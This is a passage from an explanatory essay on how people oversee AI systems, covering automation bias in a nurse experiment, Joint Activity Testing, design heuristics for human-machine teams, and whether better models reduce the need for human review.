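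The algorithm hurt participants' performance in cases they handled easily on their own. It did poorly in those cases, and participants did not reliably recognise when it was wrong. Adding the notes to the prediction made little difference, even when the notes did not support it. In Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo said that the solid red bar showing the prediction "swept everything else away."

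Skitka's students also followed wrong instructions, but they had other work to do at the same time, whereas these participants had only the patient's data to consider. Morey and his co-authors think the prediction changed how participants assessed the patient, and that participants were not simply saving effort. The experiment included too few licensed nurses to show whether years on a ward would protect someone from being misled by a wrong prediction. Participants also couldn't see the patient in person.

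### Testing people and AI together

The nurse experiment is an example of Joint Activity Testing, a method that Morey, Rayo and Woods's laboratory has developed since 2020. The testers choose difficult cases, some on which the AI does well, some moderately and some very badly. People work on such cases with and without the AI, and the testers compare the results separately for each level of AI performance. The invented figures below show why an average across all cases is not enough.

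| How well the AI does | Cases | AI alone correct | People alone correct | People with AI correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 80 | 76 | 60 | 74 |
| Moderately | 15 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Very badly | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| All cases | 100 | 84 | 75 | 84 |

People with this AI do much better overall than people without it. But on the five cases where the AI is badly wrong, they get only one right instead of four. If those five are the dying patients, the hospital may be worse off with the AI. The table also shows that people with the AI do no better overall than the AI alone. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of research in this area, describes a study in which chemists were right about 66% of the time and machines about 72%. A partnership that scored 70% would be better than the chemists but worse than the machines alone, so comparing it only with the chemists would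 be misleading.

Tests like this are slow and expensive, and most of the laboratory's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) notes that most AI needs testing on many cases, but people can work through only a few. The testing also tends to come late in development, when changes are difficult. Agents are even harder to test because a single task may take hours and the agent may do it differently each time, so one trial per task is not enough.

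Morey and his co-authors say that joint testing is currently the only reliable way to predict how people and AI will perform together in real work. That is a strong claim about a method they invented, and they do not report whether their results matched what later happened in hospitals. Ten cases also show only how people respond to an unfamiliar tool. A test that short cannot capture later changes like those among Claude Code's users, who were still changing their habits after hundreds of sessions.

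### Proposals for designers

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, turn the joint cognitive systems tradition into 14 rules of thumb. They drew the rules from 120 articles and revised them twice after feedback from designers and human factors specialists. Several rules restate older demands, such as making modes clear and behaviour predictable. Three more directly address the problems found in the recent studies.

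One approach is to make the machine no more assertive than it needs to be. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how assertive they are. The least assertive only show data, others highlight or recommend, and the most assertive interrupt people or take over from them. They treat any system that makes an inference as at least moderately assertive. The red bar in the nurse experiment was assertive enough to outweigh the evidence next to it.

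The display must also help people see where the machine's model of the world is wrong, even if the machine cannot detect the error itself. A designer can do this by putting the machine's conclusion beside the data it used and the data it did not. For example, a coding agent's summary could appear next to the actual test results and a list of the files the agent changed. The nurses' results suggest that this may not be enough if the conclusion is still the most prominent thing on the screen.

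The third is that people must have time to take a larger part in the work when necessary. Otherwise, they are responsible for actions they cannot control, the double bind that Woods described in 1985. By this standard, a company that doubles its reviewers' load has a design problem even if every reviewer is conscientious. Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether the rules improve designs.

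Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting how much a person has to review according to how busy they are. Their example is a submarine technician who maintains the combat systems and might also have to watch a cybersecurity display for nearly a thousand devices. The computer would estimate the technician's workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels. In busy periods, it would deal with minor alerts itself and show only the most serious. Since this might lead the technician to approve whatever appears, the computer would keep a record of everything it had hidden and sometimes require the technician to review a routine case. The proposal has no results yet.

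*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) argues that most models of automation involve one person and one machine, whereas fighting a wildfire involves many teams and many devices. It proposes that people and AI share tasks and pass them back and forth as conditions change, as good human teams do. This would suit events that nobody planned for. But the team would also have to keep track of who is doing what, and people already find it difficult to keep track of an autopilot with a fixed set of modes.

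Agents can also start some of this coordination themselves by asking the user for clarification, which none of the autopilots described earlier does. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Would better models remove the problem?

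One objection is that all this effort goes into managing errors that better models will stop making. The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and people miss 30% of its errors, so three errors get through in every 100 cases. If a better model is wrong in only 2% of cases, but people trust it more and miss 80% of its errors, 1.6 get through. Even if people stopped checking the better model altogether, only two would get through.

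However, if people use the better model to do three times as much work, the number of errors that get through rises from 3 to 4.8. The software company's output of pull requests grew by about that much. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, or more serious.

There is some evidence that people check better AI less. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of recruiters who assessed job applications with AI of different quality. Recruiters with visibly poor AI stayed vigilant, spent longer on each application and checked the AI's claims, while those with better AI worked faster and left more to it. Dell'Acqua does not recommend using worse AI, and the example above shows why. Less checking is a drawback to weigh against the better model's accuracy, and it may be a small one.

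A second form of the objection is that people should do less of the checking. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. They did worse on tasks that involved making decisions, but better on tasks that involved creating something. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own.

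Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to worse outcomes does not follow. Suppose a person alone gets 75 cases in 100 right. With an AI that gets 70 right alone, they get 80 together, and with an AI that gets 95 right alone, they get 90. The second pair counts as a loss in the review because it does worse than its AI alone, but it gets ten more cases right than the first pair. The finding is better evidence for leaving some decisions to the AI alone.

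The software company moved partly in that direction when it shifted most of its review to AI tools, and its rough measures of quality did not decline. Most actions by agents are also easy to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person has little reason to approve each of the others in advance if someone will notice a mistake and easily reverse it.

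People need skill to notice an AI's mistakes. Tuck School of Business professors argue in a working paper, discussed in the school's *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, that expertise is especially at risk when AI is generally reliable but inconsistent. On this argument, the people who check a model's work lose the most skill when the model is nearly good enough to work alone. A 2025 study in Poland found that after AI came into routine use, endoscopists detected precancerous growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they performed without it. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes may have contributed. Newcomers may never acquire the skill. In Scientific American, the researcher Kevin Crowston says that people who program with AI can perform well by relying on its skills without developing their own. Bainbridge reported the same worry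 about plant operators in 1983.

The case for removing people is therefore strongest where the AI clearly outperforms them, its mistakes are easy to reverse, and something other than a tired reviewer will reveal them. It is weaker in a hospital, where neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better on every case. A software company could test whether human review makes a difference by randomly choosing which AI-written changes a person reviews and counting the faults that appear in each group over the following year. If it made none, that would be a much better reason to stop reviewing than a rate of reversals that has stayed flat.
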